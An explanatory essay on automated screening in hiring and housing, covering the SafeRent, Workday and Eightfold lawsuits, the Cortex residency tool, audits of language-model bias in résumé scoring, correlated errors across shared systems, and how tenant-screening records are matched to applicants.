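# Automated Screening in Hiring, Housing and Security, and the Case for Human Review

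## What automated screening is and why people ask for a human reviewer

Automated screening means using software to sort people who are seeking a job, a home or permission to travel. The software, known as an automated decision system, turns data about a person into a score, rank, flag or recommendation that makes or shapes the decision. Employers use these systems to get through large numbers of applications, landlords to estimate who will pay the rent, and border and aviation agencies to pick out travellers for extra checks. People who lose out often ask for a human to review their case. Some new laws provide for this, though it is much less clear that human review improves the result.

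Mary Louis's rental application shows how automated screening works. Early in 2021 she applied to Granada Highlands, an apartment complex in Malden, Massachusetts. A federal housing voucher, which the local housing authority pays directly to the landlord, covered about 69% of her rent. For more than two months the management company kept asking her for documents, including her birth certificate, her Social Security number, and information about her son and granddaughter. Shelterforce (2025) reported that nobody asked her for proof that she could pay the rent. On May 27 she got an email turning her down. SafeRent Solutions, a company that scores prospective tenants, had given her 324, and she needed 443. According to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), the 11-page report had the words "Score recommendation: DECLINE" next to her score but did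 not explain how SafeRent had calculated it or what it meant.

On July 6, Louis wrote back offering landlord references to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. Four minutes later, the management company, Metropolitan, replied that it did "not accept appeals" and could not override the screening. She took a less desirable apartment for $200 more a month. Her lawyers describe these exchanges in an *Amended Complaint* (2022) against SafeRent and Metropolitan. SafeRent settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, so the complaint's wider claims about the score never went to trial.

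### Five steps from form to refusal

Screening for jobs, homes and security differs a great deal in detail, but the sequence is the same.

1. Someone collects data. SafeRent discloses that it uses credit-bureau data, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and eviction records. A hiring system starts from the résumé and the job posting, a security system from a traveller's identity and booking details.
2. The system matches the data to a person. A credit file, a court record or a watch-list entry is useful only if it belongs to this applicant and not to somebody else with the same name.
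3. It computes a score or a flag. A score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to show some outcome, such as paying the rent or staying in a job. SafeRent's runs from 200 to 800. Eightfold AI's *AI-powered talent matching* describes a hiring score from 0 to 5, which the company's model derives from past applications and their outcomes. A flag is a yes-or-no alert that someone matches a list entry or a risk rule.
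4. A threshold turns the score into a result. This is the cut-off between acceptance, rejection and further checks. In an example from the Louis complaint, a landlord accepts anyone at 500 or above, accepts those from 450 to 499 with conditions (commonly a larger deposit), and rejects the rest.
5. Someone, or another piece of software, acts on the result by sending the refusal, passing over the résumé or taking the traveller aside.

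Louis could argue her case only at the end of this sequence, but the cause of her rejection came earlier. Her lawyers allege that SafeRent's model ignored her voucher, which covered the part of her rent most certain to be paid. The landlord could not change that, because SafeRent lets its customers choose the minimum score but not the formula. Metropolitan had chosen a minimum without being able to see how the score was calculated.

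### Two errors and one threshold

Any threshold produces both false positives, people the system wrongly flags or rejects as risks, and false negatives, people it wrongly clears. Suppose 1,000 people apply for apartments, of whom 900 would pay reliably and 100 would fall behind. With an imperfect score, the landlord's choice of minimum might produce the following results (the numbers are invented).

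| Minimum score | Reliable payers rejected (false positives) | Non-payers accepted (false negatives) | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 450 | 150 | 35 | 215 |
| 500 | 300 | 15 | 385 |

Raising the minimum score from 400 to 500 turns away 45 more people who would have fallen behind on rent, but also 240 more who would have paid, or more than five for every bad tenant avoided. Lowering it does the reverse. No minimum eliminates both errors, and only a score that separates the two groups better can reduce both at once. The counts also depend on the base rate, which is the share of all screened people who are risks. The base rate matters most in security screening, where it is tiny.

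Where to put the threshold is therefore a judgement about whose losses count for more, and the landlord usually sees only one kind of mistake. Landlords know when a tenant stops paying, but they rarely learn that an applicant they rejected would have paid. Monica Douglas, the second named plaintiff in the SafeRent case, is a rare example of a rejected applicant who later got the chance to pay. She was also refused because of her score, partly over an eviction that she said had happened because her landlord wanted the unit for a relative. A housing group helped her appeal, she got the apartment, and by her lawyers' account she has paid on time since. Without the appeal, the landlord could have believed that refusing her had avoided a risk, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

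### Deciding, recommending and ranking

How much a score matters depends on how it is used in the decision. Some systems decide without a person, for example by automatically rejecting applications that score below a cut-off. Others make a recommendation, and a person decides. Others only set the order in which a recruiter or an officer sees people, without removing anyone from the list.

These differences depend on how an organisation uses the software as much as on the software itself. SafeRent's report contained a recommendation that Metropolitan could in principle have ignored. Metropolitan's staff said they could not, so the recommendation decided Louis's application. The judge in her case found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that property owners relied solely on the score, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database.

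The same question is at the centre of a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to take in and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none, accuses the company of discriminating against older applicants, among others. Workday told ITPro that its tools make no hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. One tool compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Rita Lin held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that taking part in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically, so an applicant labelled "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. The order let the age claim go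 forward on behalf of a group but did not find that Workday had discriminated.

Ranking excludes nobody directly, but its effect on candidates depends on how far down the list people read. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri worked with the human resources staff of a large European company for *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023). The screeners aimed to spend one minute on each candidate. Some went through the whole pool, but others searched only part of it because they wanted people who met the basic requirements, not the best person available. If a screener like this needs one person and two are good enough, the one listed first gets the place. This is true even when the order has nothing to do with merit, and staff at this company could sort candidates by surname.

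The effect of position alone is harder to measure, because a sensible ranking puts better candidates at the top of the list. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) isolated it by randomising the order of some results on a site where customers look for professionals to hire. Position alone had a large effect, which fell steeply over the first few places and was nearly flat between the 11th and the 19th. The effect was considerably smaller than the team's earlier estimates from unrandomised data, so some of what looks like position bias is due to quality. The size of the effect may not carry over from marketplace customers to recruiters.

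This is why some researchers no longer treat selection as the right measure. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) takes up an argument by Singh and Joachims that fairness in a ranking concerns exposure, the amount of attention that each position brings. If a recruiter stops reading a list at 40, an applicant in 300th place gets no exposure and is in effect rejected, though nobody decided to reject them. Two job seekers suing Eightfold allege in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before a person has seen them. Eightfold says the suit is without merit, according to Fortune (2026), but does not dispute that it scores candidates from 0 to 5.

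### Before the decision or after it

"Human review" can mean oversight or appeal. In human oversight, a person sees the system's output before the decision and can override it by deciding differently. An appeal is a request for a person to look at the case again after an adverse decision, such as a refusal or a dismissal. A California law on discipline and dismissal, in force from July 2027, requires a form of oversight, according to the National Law Review. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 provides for human review after an adverse outcome, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

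Louis got neither. Douglas got an appeal on her second attempt, but it came late. She had applied because of a shooting at her old building, and after the July refusal she stayed there until mid-November.

The two arrangements also catch different mistakes. Oversight can in principle catch both false positives and false negatives, since the reviewer sees people the system rejected as well as those it cleared. Appeals correct only false positives, because nobody appeals against being accepted. They also reach only people who know they were refused, have some idea why, and have time to argue. An applicant whose résumé was ranked 300th and never read has little to appeal against. But an appeal includes the applicant's own account, which oversight usually lacks. Even if Metropolitan had asked a conscientious employee to review Louis's score in May, that employee would not have had the references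 she offered in July.

### What a reviewer is for

One reason to involve a person is to correct errors. The data may be wrong, may belong to somebody else, or may not support the conclusion. One applicant who joined Mobley's suit says she was rejected for failing to meet minimum requirements that she did meet. A reviewer could quickly check this by comparing her application with the job posting. Reviewers need the underlying information to find such errors, and according to the Louis complaint, SafeRent's customers received the score without the credit and eviction details behind it.

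Louis, by contrast, accepted that her credit was poor. She objected that the software counted her missed credit card payments but not her record of paying rent. In a case like hers, the reviewer's job is to weigh circumstances, and changes in a person's life, that the data omit. Recruiters say that this happens in hiring too. One interviewed for *Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023) described managers hiring people with none of the listed qualifications because of a personal story that wasn't on their résumé. The recruiter was recalling successes, though, and people tend to forget the hunches that failed. A papal encyclical makes a related call for mercy, meaning treatment less harsh than a rule or a record would warrant, for reasons particular to the person.

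People also want someone to be accountable for the decision. Metropolitan told Louis that an outside service had denied her tenancy, yet The Guardian found that the SafeRent report indicated that the management company had set the required score. SafeRent had chosen the data and the formula, so each company could blame the other. Mobley became suspicious when a rejection reached him at about 1:30 on a weekend morning. According to the Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*, he told the Wall Street Journal that he wondered who could be reading his application at that hour. The timing is weak evidence that no one had read it, since an employer can schedule emails for the middle of the night, but he had no way to find out. A named person with the power to change the decision would have given him a way to ask, which would have been worth something to him even if the rejection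 had stood.

However, landlords and recruiters were turning people away for their race, age or accent long before automated scoring, and a leasing agent who sees only a score has less information that could trigger prejudice. One property manager quoted in the Louis complaint said staff passed on the applicant's information, waited for a passing score and did not need to know anything else. He considered this fair and better for applicants' privacy.

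People are also inconsistent. Alvarez and colleagues simulated a screener whose judgement wavers with fatigue, and found that it could meet a quota for a protected group while still treating similar candidates differently depending on their place in the list. They also cite a study of college admissions officers in which the same applicant did better after a run of weak applicants than after strong ones. Software gives the same answer to the same input every time. This is an advantage, but when many employers buy from one vendor, it also means that a mistaken answer is repeated across employers. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that went through the hiring company pymetrics, and had its models score 1,000 applicants for every applicable position. An applicant would have to apply to at least 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of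 them below 0.1%, Fortune (2026) reported, whereas ten would be enough if the decisions were independent.

Automated screening can also save time and money. Workday's *AI Recruiting Software* page advertises a fivefold increase in recruiters' capacity and 70% fewer manual reviews. Those are a vendor's figures, but employers do handle a very large volume of applications. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform since September 2020, the period the lawsuit covers. If a person reviewed each one for a minute, as the European screeners did, the work would take about 9,000 years of full-time labor, and a good part of that time would presumably go to applications that any reader would have rejected.

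## How hiring systems rank and reject applicants

Most people who apply to a large employer never get an interview, whether people or software do the screening. An online posting by a large US company drew about 120 résumés in 2010 and more recently about 250, according to Harvard research cited in Communications of the ACM, and four to six of those applicants typically reach a first interview. Hiring software exists largely to choose the roughly 98% who are rejected.

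Software that filters applicants has been nearly universal for years. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), a report from Harvard Business School and Accenture, Joseph Fuller and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, and more than 90% said they used a recruiting system to filter or rank candidates at the start. Figures for AI in particular are less reliable, because they come from a vendor and a group of plaintiffs, who both have reasons to prefer large numbers. HireVue, which sells interviewing software, says seven in ten companies use AI in recruitment and personnel work, according to ITPro. The plaintiffs suing Eightfold say about two-thirds of large companies use such technology to sift candidates and up to 38% use it to rank and match them, according to The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge*.

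### From the form to the interview

The first filter is usually the crudest. A knock-out question asks, for example, whether the applicant has a nursing licence or can work weekends, and a wrong answer ends the application. This takes no AI, and anyone can check the rule. It fails when the requirement is a proxy for something else. An employer that asks for five years' experience because it wants competence will reject a competent applicant with four. Fuller argues that companies that want software to find the best fit at the least cost will necessarily exclude many strong candidates who need only a little extra training. Employers seem to know this, as 88% of those in his survey said their systems screened out qualified, highly skilled people for not matching the exact criteria in the job description.

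Next, a parser turns the résumé and other documents into fields such as employer, dates, degree and grades, and anything it misreads will be wrong at every later stage. For example, US hospitals use a program called Cortex to review applications for residencies, the posts in which new doctors train. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, so Cortex reads the grades off each transcript with optical character recognition (software that turns an image of text into text) and makes them comparable. In the autumn of 2025, users found that Cortex was displaying wrong grades. In *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), Thalamus, the company behind Cortex, blamed poor-quality or misaligned documents and said the tool was now more than 99.3% accurate.

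Even at 99.3% accuracy, a student with seven grades has nearly a 5% chance that at least one is wrong, if errors fall at random. They probably don't, since a school whose transcripts scan badly will produce errors for many of its students. Thalamus also said it had received only ten reports of inaccuracies, and that in every case the reviewer had found the right grade in the original documents. But a reviewer who trusted the screen and never opened the transcript would have had nothing to report, so the low count is less reassuring than it sounds. Students could not check their grades either, though the company promised them a portal for the following season.

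Matching software then compares the application with the job posting. The older method counts shared keywords. Newer systems often use embeddings, which represent each text as a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software measures the match by how close the two lists are. According to the 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday's labels from "strong" to "low" come from a tool called Candidate Skills Match, which can also return "pending" or "unable to score". A recruiter who starts with the "strong" candidates may never reach those marked "unable to score", a label that could result simply from an oddly formatted file. Matching also favours applicants who copy the posting's vocabulary and those who list skills that the posting asks for but the job doesn't need.

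A trained ranking model such as Eightfold's learns what makes a good applicant from past applications and their outcomes, rather than from criteria someone wrote down. If managers used to pass over older people, the model can repeat that pattern even without a field for age, because graduation dates and long careers indicate age. Mobley similarly alleges that a second Workday product, the Assessment Connector, detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. Workday told the judge that the product only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this at the time.

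An employer can also give the whole task to a general-purpose language model, which takes the résumé, the posting and some instructions and returns a score, a ranking or a paragraph of reasons. This is more flexible than the earlier methods. For example, a language model can use a cover letter that explains a gap in employment, which a keyword filter cannot. But names, writing style and the order of the candidates can also affect its output.

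Applicants who pass the earlier screening may still not be interviewed by a person. Adam, a designer who applied to the grocery chain Kroger in May 2024, got an invitation from HireVue to record himself answering five questions, with three minutes for each. According to The Walrus's *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI. What Could Go Wrong?*, the instructions included "Show passion!!" Software typically transcribes such recordings before a person or a model assesses them, and the transcript can be wrong. For a 2022 BBC documentary, people from different parts of Britain read out the words of a football song, and the transcription service labelled some of those with regional accents "[Voice Not Recognised]", Quartz reported.

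Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but interview tools can still score meaningless answers as if they were valid. In 2021, a reporter for MIT Technology Review answered an English-language interview by reading out a text in German. One tool gave her 6 out of 9 for her English, and another rated her a 73% match for the job. Such errors are harder for applicants to notice and challenge than a "not recognised" label, because the scores look plausible.

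### What audits of language models find

Auditors test screening models with a method from older experiments on human employers. They change the name on a résumé to suggest a woman or a man, or a Black or a white applicant, and keep everything else the same. Any consistent difference in the result must then come from the name.

For *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put 120 names on more than 500 résumés and had three embedding models match them to more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models favored white-associated names in 85% of the statistical tests and women's names in 11%. They did not prefer Black men's names to white men's in any test.

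In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and colleagues asked five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, these differences would change a person's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The effect on any one application is small, but it could add up over a hundred applications.

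David Rozado also found a preference for women in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025). He gave 22 models pairs of résumés for 70 occupations, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and asked for the better candidate. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that differences between the résumés cancelled out. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time. They chose the candidate listed first in the prompt about 63% of the time, so the order of the candidates, which is irrelevant to merit, affected the choice more than gender did.

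Both audits that varied race found Black men at a disadvantage. The conflicting results on gender may come from testing different kinds of model. Embedding models measure how similar texts are, and their developers do little to shape how they treat people. Developers train chat models further to try to remove prejudice, which could overcorrect. The audits also used different tasks, and matching a résumé to a posting, scoring it alone and choosing between two candidates can each bring out a different bias. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to the bias applicants face today. An employer can't infer even the direction of its own tool's bias from a published audit, and would have to test the model, instructions and task it uses.

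A newer concern is that language models used for screening may favor résumés they wrote themselves. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang took human-written résumés from before chatbots were common, had language models produce their own versions, and asked the models to choose between versions. The models tended to prefer their own text to both the human originals and other models' text, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own résumés. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

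Simple countermeasures aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own text cut the bias by more than half. Still, the advantage has nothing to do with the job. Applicants don't know which model an employer uses, so their safest guess is the most popular one. Someone who writes an honest and competent résumé without help is at a disadvantage that no earlier kind of screening would have created, and a recruiter looking at the shortlist would have no reason to suspect it.

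### Mobley v. Workday

None of these audits tested a commercial hiring product on an employer's real applicants. The lawsuit against Workday could eventually produce that kind of evidence, but so far the parties have mostly argued over who can be sued and under which law.

Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its software had screened him out because of his race, age and disability. Workday answered that it sold software to employers and was not an employment agency, a type of organisation that US discrimination law covers. In January 2024 Judge Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed him to try again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

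His second attempt added the theory that has allowed the case to continue: that Workday acts as the employers' agent, roughly someone to whom an employer hands over part of its own work. In July 2024 Lin found this plausible because customers had allegedly delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, 2024). She distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others. She permanently rejected the employment-agency theory and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The一 remaining claims alleged disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group much more than others.

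The evidence at that stage was circumstantial. Lin pointed to more than 100 rejections across a wide range of jobs for which Mobley said he was qualified, and to rejection emails that arrived outside business hours or within an hour of his application. This makes it plausible that software was rejecting him, but it is weaker evidence that his age or race was the reason, because an ordinary knock-out question triggers an email just as quickly.

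In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The legal standard for this step was low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The ruling's only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify people, and Workday can ask the court to break up the group once more evidence is in. Workday had objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied to employers who used its tools differently or ignored them. Lin answered that they all shared one question, whether the system put people over 40 on an unequal footing, and that the answer would be the same for everyone.

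Workday argued then, and still argues, that its customers make the decisions. But even when a recruiter makes every decision personally, older applicants can lose out if the software gives them lower labels than they deserve and the recruiter works down from the best-labelled. Workday also maintained that it recommended nobody, which Lin found hard to reconcile with its website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations".

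In July 2025 Lin expanded the group to include people whose applications had gone through the AI features of HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before, and in December she approved a plan for notifying potential members. In March 2026 she held that federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so a higher court could still undo the age claim. Workday asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, and a judge refused on July 6, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

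The plaintiffs have had less success in getting evidence. Workday tests its products for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that it need not hand over the test data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler did not think Workday had waived the privilege by mentioning its testing in a published fact sheet. She also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some of those customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce records on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

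On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on another attempt by Workday to narrow the case. She allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for people living outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) add that, on her reading, Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is also liable. Lin removed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans and a claim that treated Workday as the plaintiffs' would-be employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without the court's permission.

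Lin also let stand a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Hughes alleges that the software detects signs of illness, such as medical leave and gaps in employment, and marks people down for them. Workday told HR Dive that the suit's claims are false and that its technology assesses only job qualifications. No ruling up to July 2026 decided whether the tools disfavour anyone.

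### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. Kistler has nearly 20 years' experience in product management and got no interviews for senior roles at PayPal. Bhaumik, a project manager, says Microsoft automatically rejected her two days after she applied. They argue that Eightfold's score is a consumer report, like a credit report, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a claim that doesn't require proof of discrimination. If they are right, applicants should have known about the score, agreed to it and had a chance to correct it.

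The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from outside their applications, including social media posts, location data and internet activity, and uses it to infer their abilities, attitudes and behaviour. Eightfold then allegedly supplies the results to employers, who use them to decide whom to consider. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is therefore doing what a background-check company does, because it assembles information about people and passes it to others for hiring decisions. They cite guidance from a federal regulator that extends the same idea to algorithmic scores, according to National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026).

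The objection is that Eightfold sells a tool and the employer does the assessing. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* compares it to database software, whose maker doesn't become a credit bureau just because customers store personal data in it. A good deal therefore depends on how much of the information behind a score Eightfold gathers itself and how much comes from the applicant and the employer. The complaint makes allegations about this, but no court has tested them. Even if the facts were settled, the law may leave room for doubt. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) mentions an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with a consumer, and the possibility that Eightfold does not assemble information "for the purpose of" providing reports.

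A win for the plaintiffs would give applicants a way to find out whether the scores were wrong, which Mobley has sought through years of litigation.

### Chad Markey's leaves of absence

Hughes's claim depends on how software interprets time away from work, as does a case from medicine that became public in 2026. Chad Markey, 33, was finishing at an Ivy League medical school with good grades, at least ten published papers and very warm references. He had also taken three leaves of absence because of ankylosing spondylitis, an autoimmune disease that left him unable to walk for six months. His record classed the leaves as "voluntary", but he explained the medical reasons in a letter with his applications. He applied to 82 residency programs and was shocked at how many rejected him outright, according to Futurism's *AI Appears to Be Trapping Certain Job Applicants in a Limbo*, which retells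 a longer Wired report.

Markey suspected Cortex, the program that had misread grades. Mondaq's *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories For Employers)* reports that he used AI coding tools to work out from Thalamus's patents how such a system might operate, and invented 6,000 applicants to test it. Applicants whose leave was accurately described as medical did far better than those whose leave was described more vaguely ("voluntary" in Futurism's account, "personal reasons" in Mondaq's).

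A patent covers what a company might build, and a reconstruction can't show what happened to Markey's own application. Thalamus denies that Cortex scored or ranked any applicant that season. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the national application service, also says that Thalamus does not use AI to score, filter, sort or reject applicants. But the AAMC does say that the AI reads personal statements and assesses characteristics of the applicant, starting with interest in an academic career. Thalamus' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published just before the season, had listed only the conversion of grades. A program director short of time could treat such an assessment as a reason to reject an applicant, even though it isn't itself a rejection.

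Cortex may also have been less widely used than the story implies. Thalamus says about 1,500 programs use it, but in mid-October 2025 the company said that only about 10% of programs had so far used it to evaluate and select applicants. If Markey's 82 programs were typical, about eight of them would have done so. Only five of the 82 confirmed to Wired that they were not using Cortex, but the others' silence is weak evidence that they were.

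Markey eventually emailed residency administrators directly. He then received ten offers and was due to start in psychiatry at Columbia in July 2026. People who looked at his application properly seem to have liked it, but this doesn't establish that software had kept them from looking earlier. Thalamus says that programs receive so many applications that many are read carelessly or not at all. The "voluntary leave" label was easier to find than the letter explaining it, and a tired doctor skimming a summary could have seen the label and moved on without any algorithm being involved.

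### When many employers use one system

The AAMC made Cortex free to every program in its application service from July 2025. If a tool this widely available misjudges an applicant, it can repeat the error at every program that uses it, so a given error rate can do more harm to the applicants it misjudges.

Suppose an applicant is qualified for ten jobs, and each employer's screening wrongly rejects qualified people 20% of the time. If the ten screeners make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten rely on one shared verdict, the chance is 20%. If only some of the employers share a verdict, the chance is somewhere in between.

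| How the ten employers screen | Chance that all ten wrongly reject |
|---|---|
| Ten independent screeners | about 1 in 10 million |
| Six share one verdict, four are independent | about 1 in 3,000 |
| All ten share one verdict | 1 in 5 |

Applicants average two wrongful rejections out of ten in every row, so an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find them all equally accurate. The rows differ only in how the rejections are distributed among applicants. Among 1,000 such applicants, independent screeners would give nearly everyone a few undeserved rejections and some interviews. With a shared verdict, every employer would reject the same 200 people and interview the other 800.

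Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary rejection becomes a moral problem when the same arbitrary choice shuts a person out of a large part of the job market. On their account, a single employer that rejects people for an arbitrary reason does not necessarily wrong them, since employers often do this and the applicant can go elsewhere. The a moral problem does not depend on membership in a protected group, so an applicant whose résumé happens to confuse a popular parser also has a complaint, even if discrimination law provides no remedy.

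Sharing a ranking algorithm can also hurt employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models two firms that hire in turn from the same pool. Each can rely on its own staff's judgement or on an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Each firm may do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet when both choose it, the two hires together can be worse than if both had relied on their staff. The second firm takes the next candidate on a list whose errors have already affected the first hire, whereas its own staff might have spotted someone the algorithm ranked too low.

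Shared screening also has some advantages for applicants. The number of jobs stays the same, so each person shut out leaves a place for someone else. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled a large market and found that a common evaluation gets more people into their first-choice job. It also reduces the advantage of people who can send out many applications, because extra applications no longer improve their chances. Employers in the model, however, generally hire weaker candidates than they would by judging independently.

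Early measurements of how far real systems share their mistakes gave mixed results. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. They found that training systems on the same data reliably made shared failures more common, while building them on the same underlying model had less consistent effects.

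The best evidence from hiring is the 2026 study of pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues. Applicants had to send 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to one in a thousand, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. The figure of ten implies that a typical position rejected about half of its applicants, since one half multiplied by itself ten times is about one in a thousand. The results were much closer to independence than to a system that gave each applicant the same verdict for every position, where the risk of being rejected everywhere would have stayed near a half however many applications a person sent.

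Employers that buy screening software from different vendors may still reject many of the same applicants if the vendors all build on language models. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Human recruiters' decisions aren't independent either. If ten recruiters all dislike the same accent, an applicant who has it could be rejected by all ten.

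A reviewer who overrides an applicant's bad score reverses the rejection at one company, but the next employer gets the same score. To help the applicant with other employers, the correction has to reach whoever produces the score, and applicants often don't know who that is.

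## How tenant screening turns records into a refusal

In housing, the score usually comes from a screening company that the applicant didn't choose and may never have heard of. US landlords buy these companies' reports, which draw on credit files, eviction cases and criminal records. Federal law regulates the companies much as it does credit bureaus. Much of what the public knows about the process comes from two lawsuits against one company, SafeRent, formerly called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions.

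### From the form to the report

*Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, gives the more detailed account. It followed a ten-day trial over CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's product for screening criminal records. A leasing agent types the applicant's name, date of birth and current address into a website. The program searches more than half a billion criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions and returns a report almost instantly. The report also marks the applicant's credit as "accepted", "accepted with conditions" or "declined".

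The landlord decides in advance which criminal records matter. CoreLogic sorts offences into 36 types, and for each type the landlord sets four lookback periods, making 144 settings in all. Each period is the number of years for which a felony conviction, any other conviction, a felony charge or any other charge counts against an applicant. A landlord can count a conviction for up to 99 years, even though the risk it signals fades with time, and a charge alone for up to seven. Landlords who didn't know what to enter sometimes asked CoreLogic, whose account managers told them what other customers had chosen but left the decision to them. A harsh setting could spread this way without anyone checking whether it kept out bad tenants.

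Even so, the filter helps many applicants. CoreLogic also sells an unfiltered search, which found criminal records for 14% of one pool of applicants. CrimSAFE reported records for only 6% of the same pool, because landlords had set it to leave out the rest.

With the SafeRent Score, by contrast, the landlord sets only the minimum score. According to the *Amended Complaint*, some landlords change that minimum depending on how full the building is, so an applicant who is rejected when few units are vacant could have passed when there were more vacancies.

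### Whose record is it?

None of these settings help if the record belongs to someone else. CoreLogic keeps its matching rules secret, but record matching generally works like this:

1. The program puts the applicant's name into a standard form, so that capital letters and hyphens don't matter.
2. It pulls every record under that name, and often under similar names, because clerks misspell names and people use nicknames.
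3. It compares whatever else each record contains, such as a birth date, a middle name or an address, with the applicant's details, and drops the records that conflict.
4. It attaches the remaining records to the applicant's report.

The comparison of details is the weak point, because a detail missing from a record can't conflict with the applicant's. Courts generally keep Social Security numbers out of public files. Many criminal records give only part of a birth date, and eviction records often give no birth date.

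Suppose 30,000 adults in the United States are named Maria Garcia, their birth years are spread evenly over 60 years, and one in 20 has a criminal or eviction record (the numbers are invented). A Maria Garcia who has no record applies for an apartment.

| What the record contains | Women who fit | Of those, women with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Name and year of birth | 500 | 25 |
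| Name, month and year of birth | about 42 | about 2 |
| Name and full date of birth | 1 or 2 | fewer than 0.1 |

A program that matches on name and birth year would find about 25 strangers whose records fit Maria Garcia. Even with a full date of birth, there is roughly a 7% chance that a stranger's record fits. The chance is lower than that for an applicant who shares a name with only 60 people, even if the program checks only name and birth year, because about one namesake was born in the same year and that person probably has no record. Matching on name and birth year is therefore fairly safe only for people with rare names. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned in 2021 that matching on names alone was likely to produce more errors for Hispanic, Asian and Black people, because their surnames are less varied.

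A stricter matching rule would miss records that belong to the applicant but contain a typing error or a former married name. Screening companies probably have a commercial incentive to match too loosely, because the landlord who pays for the report may eventually notice a missed eviction but has little reason to notice a stranger's record in a rejected applicant's file.

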